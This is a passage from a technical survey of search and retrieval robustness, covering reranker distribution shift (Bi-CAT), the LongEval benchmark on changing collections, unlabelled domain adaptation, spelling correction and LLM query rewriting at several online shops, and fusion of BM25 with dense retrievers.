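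In *Bi-CAT*, Srinivasan, Sheng and colleagues at Amazon (2024) use the term "conditional item distribution shift" for cases where the items a model sees for a query in use have a different distribution of features from the items paired with that query in training. In their example, a shopper searches for "15 kg laundry detergent". The relevant product in training is a 15 kg pack of washing powder and the irrelevant one is a 1 kg bottle of detergent, so the model can tell them apart by "15 kg" alone. If a new retriever then adds a 15 kg bag of basmati rice, the model is likely to judge it relevant.

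A dense retriever is less likely to learn this shortcut, because it trains on far more irrelevant items. In a batch of 128 queries, each with one relevant item, it encodes 256 texts and can compare every query with every item, which gives 16,384 pairs. Most of these pairs are obvious mismatches, such as detergent with rice. A cross-encoder would have to run 16,384 times to learn from the same pairs.

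Srinivasan and colleagues also give a geometric argument, which assumes that an unfamiliar item gets a roughly random vector whose cosine similarity to any query is close to zero. A cross-encoder would instead give the item a random score between 0 and 1 and be wrong half the time. This argument is weaker than the one from training pairs because some retrievers produce vectors that point in a narrow range of directions, as Li and colleagues found.

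The proposed repair, Bi-CAT, gives the reranker access to the dense retriever's opinion:

score(q, i) = MLP( c(q, i), cos(φ(q), φ(i)) )

c(q, i) is the vector that the cross-encoder produces for the query and item together, and the cosine is the dense retriever's similarity score. MLP is a small neural network that combines the two. The researchers train the cross-encoder and the dense retriever separately, then freeze both and train only the MLP.

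Their main test used data from an online shop with 28 million products and treated purchased products as relevant to the query. The researchers trained the rerankers on candidates from the dense retriever, then tested them on candidates from that retriever and from the shop's production system, which draws on several retrievers.

| Model | MRR@10, dense retriever's list | MRR@10, production list | Recall@25, production list |
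|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever alone | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.599 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.556 |
| Bi-CAT | 0.072 | 0.099 | 0.569 |

The cross-encoder scored higher on the production list than on the familiar list, although the paper describes a significant drop there. Its ranking of products got worse only relative to the dense retriever's, going from 6% better on the familiar list to 10% worse on the production list.

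On the production list, Bi-CAT recovers only enough to match the dense retriever in MRR@10, and its recall@25 is lower. A shop that always served this list could therefore drop the cross-encoder and save computation. Bi-CAT is more useful to an operator whose retrievers keep changing, because its MRR@10 is the best or joint best of the three on both lists.

Changing the retriever made little difference on MS MARCO. A cross-encoder trained on BM25's candidates scored 0.353 on BM25's candidates and 0.352 on the dense retriever's, while one trained on the dense retriever's candidates scored 0.349 and 0.355. Srinivasan and colleagues think that, with about one relevant passage per query, both retrievers return mostly random passages in their top 1,000. That seems doubtful for BM25's highest-ranked results, which share words with the query, but the experiment shows that changing the retriever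 need not lower a cross-encoder's score much.

Bi-CAT's robustness to irrelevant products depended on freezing the two models. The researchers tested how well it recognised products that exactly matched a query, using a public set of shopping queries. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Bi-CAT scored 0.812, and 0.800 after they doubled the test set by adding random irrelevant products. When they trained the cross-encoder further alongside the small network, F1 was 0.813 on the ordinary test but fell to 0.548 with the random products. The ordinary test alone would therefore give an operator no reason to prefer the frozen version.

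Bi-CAT is still vulnerable to irrelevant products that repeat the query. When the researchers put half the query's words at the start of a random product's title, even the dense retriever performed much worse, though Bi-CAT still did better than the cross-encoder. The paper's title refers to LLM-based rankers, but the rankers tested are BERT models. A prompted LLM ranker might avoid the problem because it isn't trained on any retriever's candidates, but the researchers didn't test one.

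### Collections that change from month to month

Queries, documents and which documents answer which queries all change over time, usually too slowly to notice from day to day. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, use the term "silent degradation" for the way matching between queries and documents gets worse as language and facts change and the model does not. The engine can compute a vector for a new document as soon as it arrives, but the model that produces the vector may have been trained on nothing about the product or person the document describes.

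LongEval, a yearly evaluation at the CLEF conference, measures how search systems perform as a document collection changes over time. Research teams submit systems, and the organisers test them on successive snapshots of the collection. The systems are not retrained for the later snapshots.

*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of LongEval, which drew 19 teams. Its web task used monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. Systems could train on 19 million documents and 119,341 queries from June 2022 to February 2023, and were tested on 14 million documents and 63,416 queries from March to August 2023. The further apart two snapshots are in time, the smaller the share of documents they have in common.

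The three best web systems stayed relatively stable over the six months. One of them was a simple baseline that moves a document up if users favoured it for the same query in earlier months. It requires no understanding of language, and its success suggests that many queries recur and keep the same answers. The baseline cannot help with a new query, but one team tried to extend it by grouping queries that differ only in spelling, word order or wording, so that a new variant can use the history of the old ones.

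In the later months, the RISE team's system overtook this baseline. It uses Google's Gemini model to translate and expand queries, extracts titles from the documents, and reranks without a neural network. Doing well over this period therefore did not require a compute-intensive neural reranker.

The ranking of systems can stay the same even if all of them get worse. A system's score can also fall without the system getting worse, because each month has different queries. If a dense retriever fell from 0.30 to 0.27 while BM25 fell from 0.20 to 0.18, both would have lost 10%, and the most likely reason would be that the month's queries were harder. Comparing a system's score with that of a fixed reference such as BM25 is therefore more informative than tracking the score alone. In earlier editions, the organisers also found that the most effective system was not always the most consistent.

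The relevance labels are also biased toward the search engine that supplied them, because LongEval infers them from clicks and users can click only on what the engine shows them. A system that ranks documents much as Qwant does has an advantage, and a better document that Qwant never displayed counts as irrelevant. In the edition's second task, on scientific papers, one team made use of this bias by building its entries on the first 25 results from CORE, the search engine that had supplied the clicks. That task could also hardly detect slow change, because its first snapshot ran from mid-November to mid-December 2024 and its second came from January 2025.

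The fourth and latest edition, in 2026, concentrates on scholarly search and has three snapshots. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026), a paper by one participating team, reports that the team's best entry searched the full text of papers and took time into account. But the team's development tests suggested that it was unwise to simply favour recent papers, and the paper presents the result as a case for the "calibrated use of temporal evidence". This is plausible for scholarly search, where a reader may want either the newest result or the paper that founded a field. The paper compares only the team's own entries, so it doesn't show how they compare with a good dense retriever.

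### Training for a collection without labels

An operator with a new collection usually has the documents but no queries with relevance labels. Of the three main training remedies, two use the new documents and the third makes better use of the old training queries.

**Synthetic queries** supply the training data that a new collection lacks. A language model writes a query that a passage from the collection would answer. The retriever then trains on this pair, with other passages as irrelevant examples. For a passage on a drug's side effects, the model might write "is it safe to drive after taking" followed by the drug's name. The retriever then learns to represent a name that was rare or absent in its earlier training data.

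Some passages chosen as irrelevant will in fact answer the query. GPL, a method that Wang, Thakur and colleagues published in 2022, deals with this by having a cross-encoder score each pair. The retriever learns to reproduce the difference between two of these scores:

L = (1/N) Σ [ (s(q, p⁺) − s(q, p⁻)) − (c(q, p⁺) − c(q, p⁻)) ]²

where s is the retriever's score, c the cross-encoder's, and N the number of examples. If the cross-encoder gives the two passages 9 and 4 and the retriever gives them 6 and 4, the margins are 5 and 2, and this example adds 9 to the sum. If the supposedly irrelevant passage is just as good, the cross-encoder's margin is near zero and the retriever doesn't learn to push that passage away.

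On six specialised datasets, GPL raised nDCG@10 by up to 0.093 over a strong dense retriever without adaptation. However, the method depends on two models that have had no more exposure to the new collection than the retriever had. A query generator trained on MS MARCO writes MS MARCO-style questions, even for a collection whose users type error codes or long descriptions of a legal dispute. This may be a serious weakness, because unfamiliar question words reduced the performance of Lupart and colleagues' dense retriever more than unfamiliar topics did. Giving the generator a few real queries from the new users as examples would probably help.

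**Continued pretraining** doesn't require queries. Before the language model learns to retrieve, it is trained on the text of the new collection, either to predict masked words or with a contrastive loss. COCO-DR, which Yu, Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the ordinary contrastive loss. Two extracts from the same document form the matching pair, and extracts from other documents serve as the irrelevant texts.

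This teaches the model which words and subjects belong together in the new collection. It doesn't teach relevance, because two extracts from one document can share a subject without either answering a question about the other. The results are therefore uneven. Only three of the six pretraining methods that Wang, Thakur and colleagues tried improved retrieval on the new collections. Combining the best of these with GPL raised nDCG@10 by an average of 0.014 over GPL alone. Later training can also erase what a model learned in pretraining, which Campos and colleagues suspected was why their pretraining on misspelled queries didn't help.

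**Distributionally robust optimisation** changes what the retriever tries to minimise on the old queries. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group of unusual queries. The robust version minimises the loss of whichever group is worst served:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. Suppose 90% of the training queries ask for facts, with a loss of 0.2, and 10% ask for instructions, with a loss of 1.0. The average loss is 0.28. A change that brings the losses to 0.15 and 1.1 lowers the average to 0.245, so ordinary training accepts it. Robust training rejects it, because the worst group's loss has risen from 1.0 to 1.1.

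Training only on the worst group at each step would be erratic, so practical versions give every group a weight and adjust the weights during training. COCO-DR clusters its MS MARCO training queries and reweights the clusters this way, so that rare kinds of query count for more. The hope is that a new collection's queries will resemble one of these rare clusters.

COCO-DR combines this reweighting with its continued pretraining. According to the paper, a version the size of BERT's smaller model had a higher average score on BEIR than other zero-shot retrievers about 60 times as large. "Zero-shot" here means that the model was trained without labelled queries from the test datasets, although its pretraining did include their documents.

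If no cluster in the training set contains a certain kind of query, such as a programmer's error message, reweighting can't prepare the model for it. Reweighting can also do harm when a group's loss is high because of flawed labels. MS MARCO labels only one passage for most queries, so a cluster of broad questions with many good answers may have a high loss whatever the model does, and reweighting would then make the training focus on labelling errors.

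These methods were developed for models of about BERT's size. General LLM retrievers have already been trained on much more varied text, so they probably gain less from adaptation. Each adaptation also requires re-encoding the whole collection with a much larger model, and a collection that changes every month would need this repeatedly. While the new collection is still unfamiliar, merging the retriever's results with BM25's may be a precaution that takes less computation, since it requires no retraining.

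## Correcting and rewriting queries before ranking

A search engine can also change the query instead of the retriever. Spelling correction replaces what the user typed with what the user probably meant. Query rewriting replaces or supplements a correctly spelled query with one more likely to find the right documents. Both can also turn a good query into a bad one, in which case even a perfect ranking model orders results for the wrong request.

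### Choosing the most probable intended query

The traditional method of spelling correction is the noisy channel. It treats the typed query q as an intended query that a channel, here the user's memory and fingers, may have garbled. The corrector chooses the candidate c with the highest value of

P(c) × P(q | c)

P(c), the probability that somebody wants to search for c, comes from a language model. P(q | c), the probability that somebody who means c types q, comes from an error model. The typed query is also a candidate, since most queries contain no error. According to *Speller100*, a Microsoft post about Bing's spelling corrector, search engines have usually built the language model from web documents and the error model largely from users' reactions to earlier corrections.

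Suppose a small company makes a camera bag called the Nikom, and a shopper types "nikom bag". All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Intended query | Searches per million | Chance of typing "nikom bag" | Product, per million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nikon bag | 500 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 84% |
| nikom bag | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 16% |
| nike bag | 2,000 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

When someone types "nikom bag", the corrector changes it to "nikon bag", because M is next to N on the keyboard and searches for Nikon bags are 2,500 times as common as searches for Nikom bags. "Nike bag" is a more popular search, but almost nobody who means it types "nikom". The correction is right for 84% of the people who type "nikom bag", but every shopper who wants the Nikom and spells it correctly gets results for Nikon.

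The corrector should act on an 84% share only if a wrong correction does less than about five times as much harm as a missed one. The worst case is a product that went on sale this morning, because nobody has searched for it yet and P(c) is close to zero. Adding product names from the shop's catalogue to the language model would help.

### The neural correctors of 2020 and 2021

In October 2020, Google announced a spelling system built on a deep neural network. The company said one query in ten was misspelled, and that this change improved spelling more than all its changes of the previous five years. 9to5Google's *Google Search significantly improving ‘Did you mean’ spell correction* (2020) reported that the system would work through the "Did you mean" prompt.

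According to a 2021 Google post, the company's older spelling system replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard until it reached a popular term. The new network takes the whole query into account, has more than 680 million parameters and runs in under two milliseconds. It can correct "average home coast" to "average home cost", an error that a dictionary check would miss because "coast" is a real word. Google also noted that many misspelled queries appear only once, so a list of known errors could never cover them.

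Microsoft's Speller100 followed in February 2021 (The Next Web, 2021). Bing already corrected spelling well in about two dozen languages, and Speller100 extended this to more than 100. Most of the new languages had too little user feedback to build an error model, so Microsoft inserted, deleted, replaced and rotated letters in ordinary text from web pages and trained a network to restore the original. This pretraining alone found the right correction for about half of the errors in languages with no training data, which Microsoft considered far too few. Microsoft then built about a dozen models, each for a family of related languages, so that what a model learned from German or Dutch would carry over to Luxembourgish.

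In Bing's live tests, the number of pages without results fell by up to 30%, and users reworded their queries by hand 5% less often. Microsoft's post also reports that clicks on any item on the page rose from single digits to 70%. These click figures almost certainly don't cover all Bing searches, but Microsoft doesn't specify in the post which searches they cover.

Microsoft put the share of misspelled queries at about 15%. Both companies' figures are below every break-even share calculated earlier for CAPOT, the method that retrains only the query encoder, so at these rates CAPOT would lower average quality on all four measures. Google says in another post, *How AI powers great search results*, that it keeps using older systems, such as its early speller, when it develops new ones.

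### How often correctors change correct queries

Large language models cover far more names than a dictionary, but they also change more queries that were already correct. In *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026) tested several correctors for Amazon's music search on 1,618 queries, of which 28.7% were already correct. Their own corrector is a small six-layer neural network trained mostly on artificial misspellings of titles in the music catalogue. The third column below is calculated from the paper's other figures and is approximate, because the paper's F1 scores for the first two correctors don't quite fit those figures.

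| Corrector | Correct queries left unchanged | Misspelled queries fixed exactly | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymSpell, a dictionary method | 65% | 5% | under 1 ms |
| Small neural model | 88% | 22% | under 4 ms |
| Claude Haiku, prompted | 53% | 46% | about 800 ms |

Claude Haiku fixes about twice as many misspelled queries as the small model but alters nearly half of the correct ones. Most real queries are correct, so these alterations matter more in practice than on the test set. If one query in ten were misspelled and these rates held, then out of 1,000 queries the small model would fix 22 and alter 105 correct ones, while Claude Haiku would fix 46 and alter 419.

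These rates probably don't hold in live traffic. Garg and colleagues chose the test queries to cover all the Japanese scripts, and the small model did worst on queries that mix scripts, leaving only 69% of the correct ones unchanged. Some alterations are also harmless. Claude Haiku expanded one short query into the band name Mr.Children, which counts as an error even though the researchers call such expansions semantically reasonable. The search might well have found the right songs anyway. Amazon launched the small model in November 2025 and reports a substantial increase in listening in Japan, but gives no figure.

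*GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in Chinese queries on the video platform Kuaishou. When a query is short and ambiguous, a language model tends to produce frequent phrases. It may also "correct" a deliberate pun, such as a word for "future prospects" written with the similar-sounding character for "money".

Their corrector, GUIDE, limits what can change. Most Chinese typing errors replace a character with one that sounds the same, so GUIDE assigns one code to all characters with the same pronunciation, ignoring tone. A model receives these codes and reconstructs the original characters. A second model does the same for characters that look alike. When the two models propose different corrections, GUIDE keeps the one whose probability is closer to that of the typed query, which makes drastic changes less likely.

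GUIDE's training also deals with the problem of new names. Each training query has the weight

w = log(1 + c) × exp(−λ × age)

where c is the number of searches for it and λ sets how quickly old queries lose influence. The logarithm reduces the advantage of popular queries. A query with a million searches has only twice the weight of an equally recent one with a thousand.

On Kuaishou's own queries, 67% of GUIDE's changes were correct, compared with 7% for a prompted Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The comparison favours GUIDE because it was trained on 180 million texts from that platform. On a public dataset, GUIDE's best F1 score was 0.489. The same Qwen3 model scored almost as high, 0.476, when its output had to stay close to the typed characters in sound or shape, so that constraint seems to account for much of the benefit. In a live test, GUIDE corrected the searches that Kuaishou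 suggests to users, and the share of misspelled suggestions fell from 2.01% to 0.40%. This is weaker evidence about queries that users type themselves.

### Rewriting with a relevance label at JD.com

A keyword index may miss a jacket whose title contains "New Balance" when a shopper types "NB down jacket", even though the query is spelled correctly. Online shops rewrite queries to find such products. Rewriting can again change the meaning, for example by turning "Xiaomi pad" into "tablet", which brings in other brands.

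In *Relevance Matters*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a query rewriter at the Chinese retailer JD.com that also predicts whether its own rewrite is relevant. They took a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, pretrained it further on shopping text, and then trained it in two more stages.

Supervised fine-tuning used about 5.6 million query-rewrite pairs. The rewrites came from JD.com's previous rewriter, and the researchers kept a pair only if the rewrite retrieved at least one product that users had clicked after the original query. Each pair had a tag of 1 if JD.com's relevance model scored the retrieved products above a threshold for the original query, and 0 otherwise. Training the new model to generate both the rewrite and the tag raised relevance but lowered recall, compared with training on rewrites alone.

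In reinforcement learning, the model writes several rewrites for a query, an offline copy of the search engine runs them, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward:

reward = wording × (relevance × new products + clicked products) × tag

The wording factor favours rewrites that differ from the original query without being long. The relevance factor measures how well the retrieved products match the original query, according to the relevance model. The new-products factor is the number of products that only the rewrite finds, divided by the number that the original query finds. The clicked-products factor counts retrieved products that users had clicked, with more weight for higher positions. The last factor is 1 if the model's tag is right and 0 if it is wrong.

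The reward multiplies the number of new products by relevance, so finding hundreds of irrelevant products adds little to it. A rewrite that changes the query's meaning can still earn a reward if the model correctly tags it as irrelevant. The engine discards rewrites with that tag before searching.

Dai and colleagues also trained versions with only parts of the reward. Recall here measures how well the rewrites, after filtering by tag, retrieve products that users clicked.

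| Training | Recall | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.7% | 72.3% |
| Then rewarded for new products only | 47.2% | 34.0% |
| Then rewarded for relevance only | 34.1% | 84.2% |
| Then rewarded for clicked products only | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Then full reward without the tag | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| Then full reward | 67.9% | 69.7% |

Rewarding only new products trains the model to write queries about something else, while rewarding only relevance presumably trains it to write near-copies that are safe but find little. Adding the tag to the reward recovers 5.5 points of relevance but lowers recall by 2.2 points. The final model's rewrites are still less relevant than they were before reinforcement learning, although the abstract presents improved relevance as a main result. Of the rewards in the table, only clicked products raised both relevance and recall, and the gains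 were slight.

JD.com's relevance model supplied both the reward and the relevance scores, so the scores can't be used to detect rewrites that exploit the model's mistakes. Human labels provide an independent check on the tags, but the two agreed for only 81.5% of 1,000 pairs.

The live test covered 10% of traffic for seven days and compared the new rewriter with the previous one. The share of users who bought something rose by 0.181% and the click-through rate by 0.082%, both in relative terms. The paper reports no margin of error for these small gains. Value per visitor rose by 0.106% overall but by between 0.24% and 0.49% in each of the three query groups (common, middling and rare), and the paper doesn't explain why the overall gain is smaller than the gain in every group.

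### Expanding and then filtering at Taobao

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe LEAPS, a system that handles long conversational queries on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Their example is a query for a men's linen blazer between 500 and 800 yuan for a beach wedding, with no solid black and no large patterns. A search engine that requires every condition to match may find nothing, while a search for "linen blazer men" returns too many products.

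LEAPS adds one language model before the existing search engine and another after it. The first, the Query Expander, writes several simpler queries, and the engine runs them all and pools the results. The second, the Relevance Verifier, checks each product against the original request and removes those that don't match. It reads product details, text in images, reviews and prices as well as titles. About ten annotators labelled some 800,000 query-product pairs to train it.

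The researchers trained the Verifier first and then used it to train the Expander in three stages:

- **Learning how shoppers talk.** They turned product titles into short standard queries, and another language model wrote a colloquial request to match each one.
- **Learning which conditions to drop.** A program split each request into a product and its attributes, and tried the product with every combination of them. The Expander learned to write the four queries with the highest share of relevant results. For "quiet portable air conditioner", it may be better to drop "quiet", which sellers label inconsistently.
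- **Learning to vary the queries.** Reinforcement learning rewarded the whole set of queries with the number of different relevant products among 100 results, divided by 100.

The last reward discourages both repetition and changes of meaning. Suppose four queries each return 25 products, of which 20 are relevant. If all the products are different, the reward is 0.80. If two queries return the same products, it falls to 0.60. It also falls to 0.60 if one query drifts to another subject, because the Verifier checks that query's results against the original request and rejects them all.

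This depends on the Verifier being right. It matched trained annotators' verdicts in about 95% of 5,000 cases. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning on 1,000 queries with human labels as the reward, the resulting Expander's F1 score differed by only 0.01.

For the offline test, annotators judged the first 20 results for 10,000 Taobao queries without using the Verifier.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
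|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao's ordinary retrieval | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LEAPS without the Verifier | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| LEAPS without the Expander | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted for both jobs | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LEAPS | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The Expander alone hardly improved F1, and more than half of the results were irrelevant. With the Verifier alone, too few results remained. Using both helped most on difficult queries. F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.70 for queries with four or more conditions, but only from 0.79 to 0.86 for queries with one.

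In Taobao's one-month live test of LEAPS in July 2025, the click-through rate rose from 9.4% to 11.9%, and clicks per session rose from 0.82 to 1.18. These gains are hundreds of times JD.com's, but the results are not directly comparable because Taobao tested only conversational queries and compared LEAPS with a pipeline that had no such help, while JD.com tested all kinds of queries and compared its system with an existing rewriter.

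### A reward that restrains less

Using the search engine's output as a reward doesn't guarantee that a rewriter will preserve meaning. Zhang, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *LESER*, trained a query expander for the online marketplace eBay with the reward

relevance after / relevance before + 0.1 × (products after / products before)

"After" refers to the original query and its expansions together. This limits the reward for expanding a query that already finds many products, since doubling the number of results adds only 0.1. But the formula as published has no upper limit. If a query finds 10 products and its expansions raise that to 500, the second term is 5, so the total exceeds 5 even if relevance collapses, compared with 1.1 for no expansion. JD.com's and Taobao's formulas are safer here because new products add little or nothing to the reward unless they are relevant.

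In eBay's offline test, LESER found additional products for 73% of queries but raised average relevance for only 32%. Prompted GPT-4.1 found additional products for 17% and raised average relevance for 28%. In a two-week live test, LESER improved click-through and sales, but eBay keeps the amounts confidential.

### Safeguards against a wrong correction

**Keeping the original query** limits the damage, because the engine still retrieves what the user asked for. LESER always searches with the original query as well as the expansions, and its model is prompted to return no expansions if the request is already specific, such as "black bose quietcomfort ultra headphones". An engine that searched for both "nikom bag" and "nikon bag" would have the Nikom bag among its candidates, but it would also have to rank the candidates against the typed query, or hundreds of Nikon bags could push the Nikom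 bag off the first page.

**A confidence threshold** determines whether the engine suggests a correction or applies it automatically. Google shows "did you mean" when it is fairly sure of a correction, and automatically shows the corrected results only when it is very confident. With a threshold of 95% for automatic correction, the 84% share in the example would lead only to a suggestion. The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are accurate, and they are likely to be least accurate for rare names.

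**Precomputing** lets an operator check common queries in advance and use a slower model without making users wait. Amazon's music search applies a list of verified corrections to its most frequent queries so that the neural model can't introduce errors into them. eBay stores LESER's expansions for about 600,000 frequent queries. JD.com stores up to three rewrites per query for up to 14 days, so a rewrite can miss new products. Stored results can't help with misspellings that appear only once.

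**An undo link** lets users reject a correction. When Google corrects a query automatically, it tells the user and links to a search for the original spelling. Search engines have also learned their error models from clicks on such links. But the link helps only users who notice the correction, and those who give up and leave provide no feedback to learn from.

Sometimes a query can't be safely corrected. Schwartz (2026) reported on October 12, in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, that he searched Google for a made-up string of letters. The AI Overview replied that the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and asked what he had meant. Schwartz doesn't think this behaviour is new, and he found that AI Overviews also try to answer some queries that contain typing errors.

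A noisy-channel corrector compares candidates only with each other, so it always finds a best one, even for random letters. If that candidate is a thousand times as probable as the next, its share of the total probability is over 99% and it passes any reasonable threshold, even though it may be very unlikely that anyone meant it. The engine therefore also has to check whether P(c) × P(q | c), the probability that a user meant candidate c and typed query q, is high enough in absolute terms. If it isn't, it is reasonable to ask the user what they meant, because answering takes a few seconds, while guessing could return a page of results for something they never wanted.

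### Correcting the query or training the retriever

In Zhuang's 2023 experiments, correcting the spelling first worked better than typo-aware fine-tuning alone, though typo-aware pretraining narrowed the gap.

The 60 real misspelled queries described earlier allow a rough estimate of how good a corrector has to be to match robust training. Dual self-teaching raised a BERT retriever's nDCG@10 on them from 0.276 to 0.432, and the hand-corrected queries scored 0.673. If an ordinary retriever also scored about 0.673 on corrected queries, a corrector would have to fix 39% of the misspelled ones to match dual self-teaching with BERT, or 64% to match it with CharacterBERT. A good English corrector may well fix enough, but Amazon's small Japanese model, which fixes about 22%, would not.

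This calculation leaves out harm to correct queries, which is the main argument for training the retriever instead. Self-teaching and similar methods barely change results for clean queries, whereas a corrector can turn a correct query into a different one. But a corrector helps every later stage, including keyword matching, which retriever training cannot improve. An operator can also replace the corrector without re-encoding the collection.

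Query correction is harder to justify with LLM retrievers. As calculated earlier, if one query in ten contained an error, even a perfect remedy for misspellings would raise the average nDCG@10 of general LLM retrievers by at most 0.005. If a wrong correction halves a typical score of 0.45, altering 2.5% of the correctly spelled queries would cancel that gain. An engine that combines such a retriever with BM25 would probably do better to send the corrected query to the keyword index and the query as typed to the dense retriever.

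## Combining neural scores with keyword matching within a time limit

An engine that runs BM25 and a dense retriever side by side must merge two ranked lists for every query. BM25 tends to miss rewordings and dense retrievers tend to miss rare names, so the merged list can contain a relevant passage that one retriever missed.

The combination probably protects less well against misspelled names, which hurt both methods.

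There are also few queries for which BM25 finds a relevant document when a dense retriever doesn't. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) compared BM25 with BGE-small, a dense retriever with 33 million parameters, on seven BEIR datasets. On each dataset, at most 7% of queries had a relevant document in BM25's top ten but none in the dense retriever's. The reverse was true of up to 23%.

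### Adding scores and adding ranks

The simplest way to merge the lists is a weighted sum of the two scores:

fused score = α × dense score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

where α is between 0 and 1. BM25 scores can run into the dozens, while a cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so the engine first rescales each list to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

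Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, found that the choice of rescaling method matters little and that a handful of labelled queries is enough to choose α for a new collection.

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The sum is over the lists. According to *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024), the constant 60 gave the best average result in the 2009 paper that introduced the method. It gives neighbouring ranks nearly equal scores, so first place is worth less than 2% more than second.

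| Document | BM25 rank | Dense rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |

B wins because both methods rank it near the top. That is usually sensible, but the query might contain a part number that appears only in A. A's BM25 score might then be 30, B's 14 and the lowest 10, so A's rescaled score is 1.0 and B's is 0.2. If their rescaled dense scores are 0.3 and 0.9, a weighted sum with a dense weight α of 0.5 gives A 0.65 and B 0.55, so A wins. With α at 0.7, B wins again, by 0.69 to 0.51. RRF can't account for the size of A's BM25 lead.

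RRF also heavily penalizes documents that are missing from one list. *Intelligent Scientific Literature Explorer using Machine Learning (ISLE)* (2025) explains that such a document receives no score from that list. A passage that BM25 ranks first and the dense retriever misses therefore scores 0.0164, slightly less than a passage ranked 61st in both lists (0.0165), even though BM25 was meant to help in this situation. Bruch and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the missing scores before they merge the lists.

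### When a weak list spoils a strong one

Merging a weak list with a strong one can also give worse results than the strong list alone, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing the Blend* when they tested hybrid retrieval on 11 datasets. On the argument dataset Touché-2020, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.650 and the dense retriever 0.390, and the list merged with RRF scored 0.604. On a set of Chinese news questions, the dense retriever was stronger (0.543 against 0.222), and the merged list scored 0.440. Merging helped on a set of duplicate questions, where the two methods were almost equal (0.401 and 0.408) and the merged list scored 0.463. Retrieving more candidates from each method did not solve the problem.

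Chauhan and Agarwal found the same pattern. The weighted sum in the table uses an α of 0.7, and the last two columns give the share of queries for which it did worse or better than the dense retriever alone.

| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | RRF | Weighted sum | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 10% | 15% |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 | 15% | 23% |
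| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 18% | 33% |
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 | 19% | 22% |
| SciDocs (citations) | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 | 21% | 26% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 | 14% | 72% |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 | 8% | 12% |

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) beat the dense retriever only on NFCorpus and TREC-COVID, where dense retrieval and keyword matching performed about equally well. RRF is nevertheless the recommended or only fusion method in many search products. It does worse partly because it gives both lists equal weight. When Chauhan and Agarwal gave it the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights as the weighted sum, the gap between the two methods shrank by 25% to 73% on the other five datasets.

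The weighted sum raised the average score on all seven datasets, but the gains were mostly small, and a sizeable minority of queries got worse results. For about nine in ten of the few queries that only BM25 had answered, the merged list scored lower than BM25's own.

A stronger dense retriever gains less from adding BM25. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, the weighted sum raised the average score on five datasets but lowered the ArguAna score from 0.674 to 0.638. The larger general LLM retrievers outscore BM25 by more than 0.2 on BEIR, so they may gain even less. Protection against altered queries may be the better reason to keep BM25, but these experiments didn't measure it because they used the datasets' ordinary queries.

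The choice of merging method matters less if a good reranker follows. After a cross-encoder reordered the top 30 candidates, the dense and weighted-sum candidates scored within 0.011 of each other on six datasets. But on ArguAna, the cross-encoder lowered the dense retriever's score from 0.595 to 0.479.

### LinkedIn's experience in 2021

A fixed formula gives keyword matching the same weight for every query. A trained ranker can instead take keyword and neural scores as inputs and learn how to combine them. *Deep Natural Language Processing for LinkedIn Search Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a ranker and four other uses of neural networks in LinkedIn's search.

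A convolutional network turned the query and each field of a document into vectors. A smaller network then combined their cosine similarities with features that LinkedIn's engineers had designed by hand, and produced a score. The existing ranker, built with the decision-tree software XGBoost, used only those hand-designed features.

On its own, the neural model treated related words as equivalent, matching professors' profiles to the query "student". Similarly, a search for "facebook" should not return people who work at LinkedIn, although both companies run social networks. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by including handcrafted features such as keyword matching. The table gives the change in nDCG@10 relative to the XGBoost ranker.

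| Ranker | People search | Help centre |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, with handcrafted features | +3.02% | +11.56% |
| Neural, without them | −4.52% | +11.07% |

The handcrafted features hardly mattered in the help centre, where users ask questions in ordinary sentences. The neural model could match "how to hide my profile updates" to an article called "Sharing Profile Changes with Your Network". Searching for people depends more on the exact names of companies, schools and jobs.

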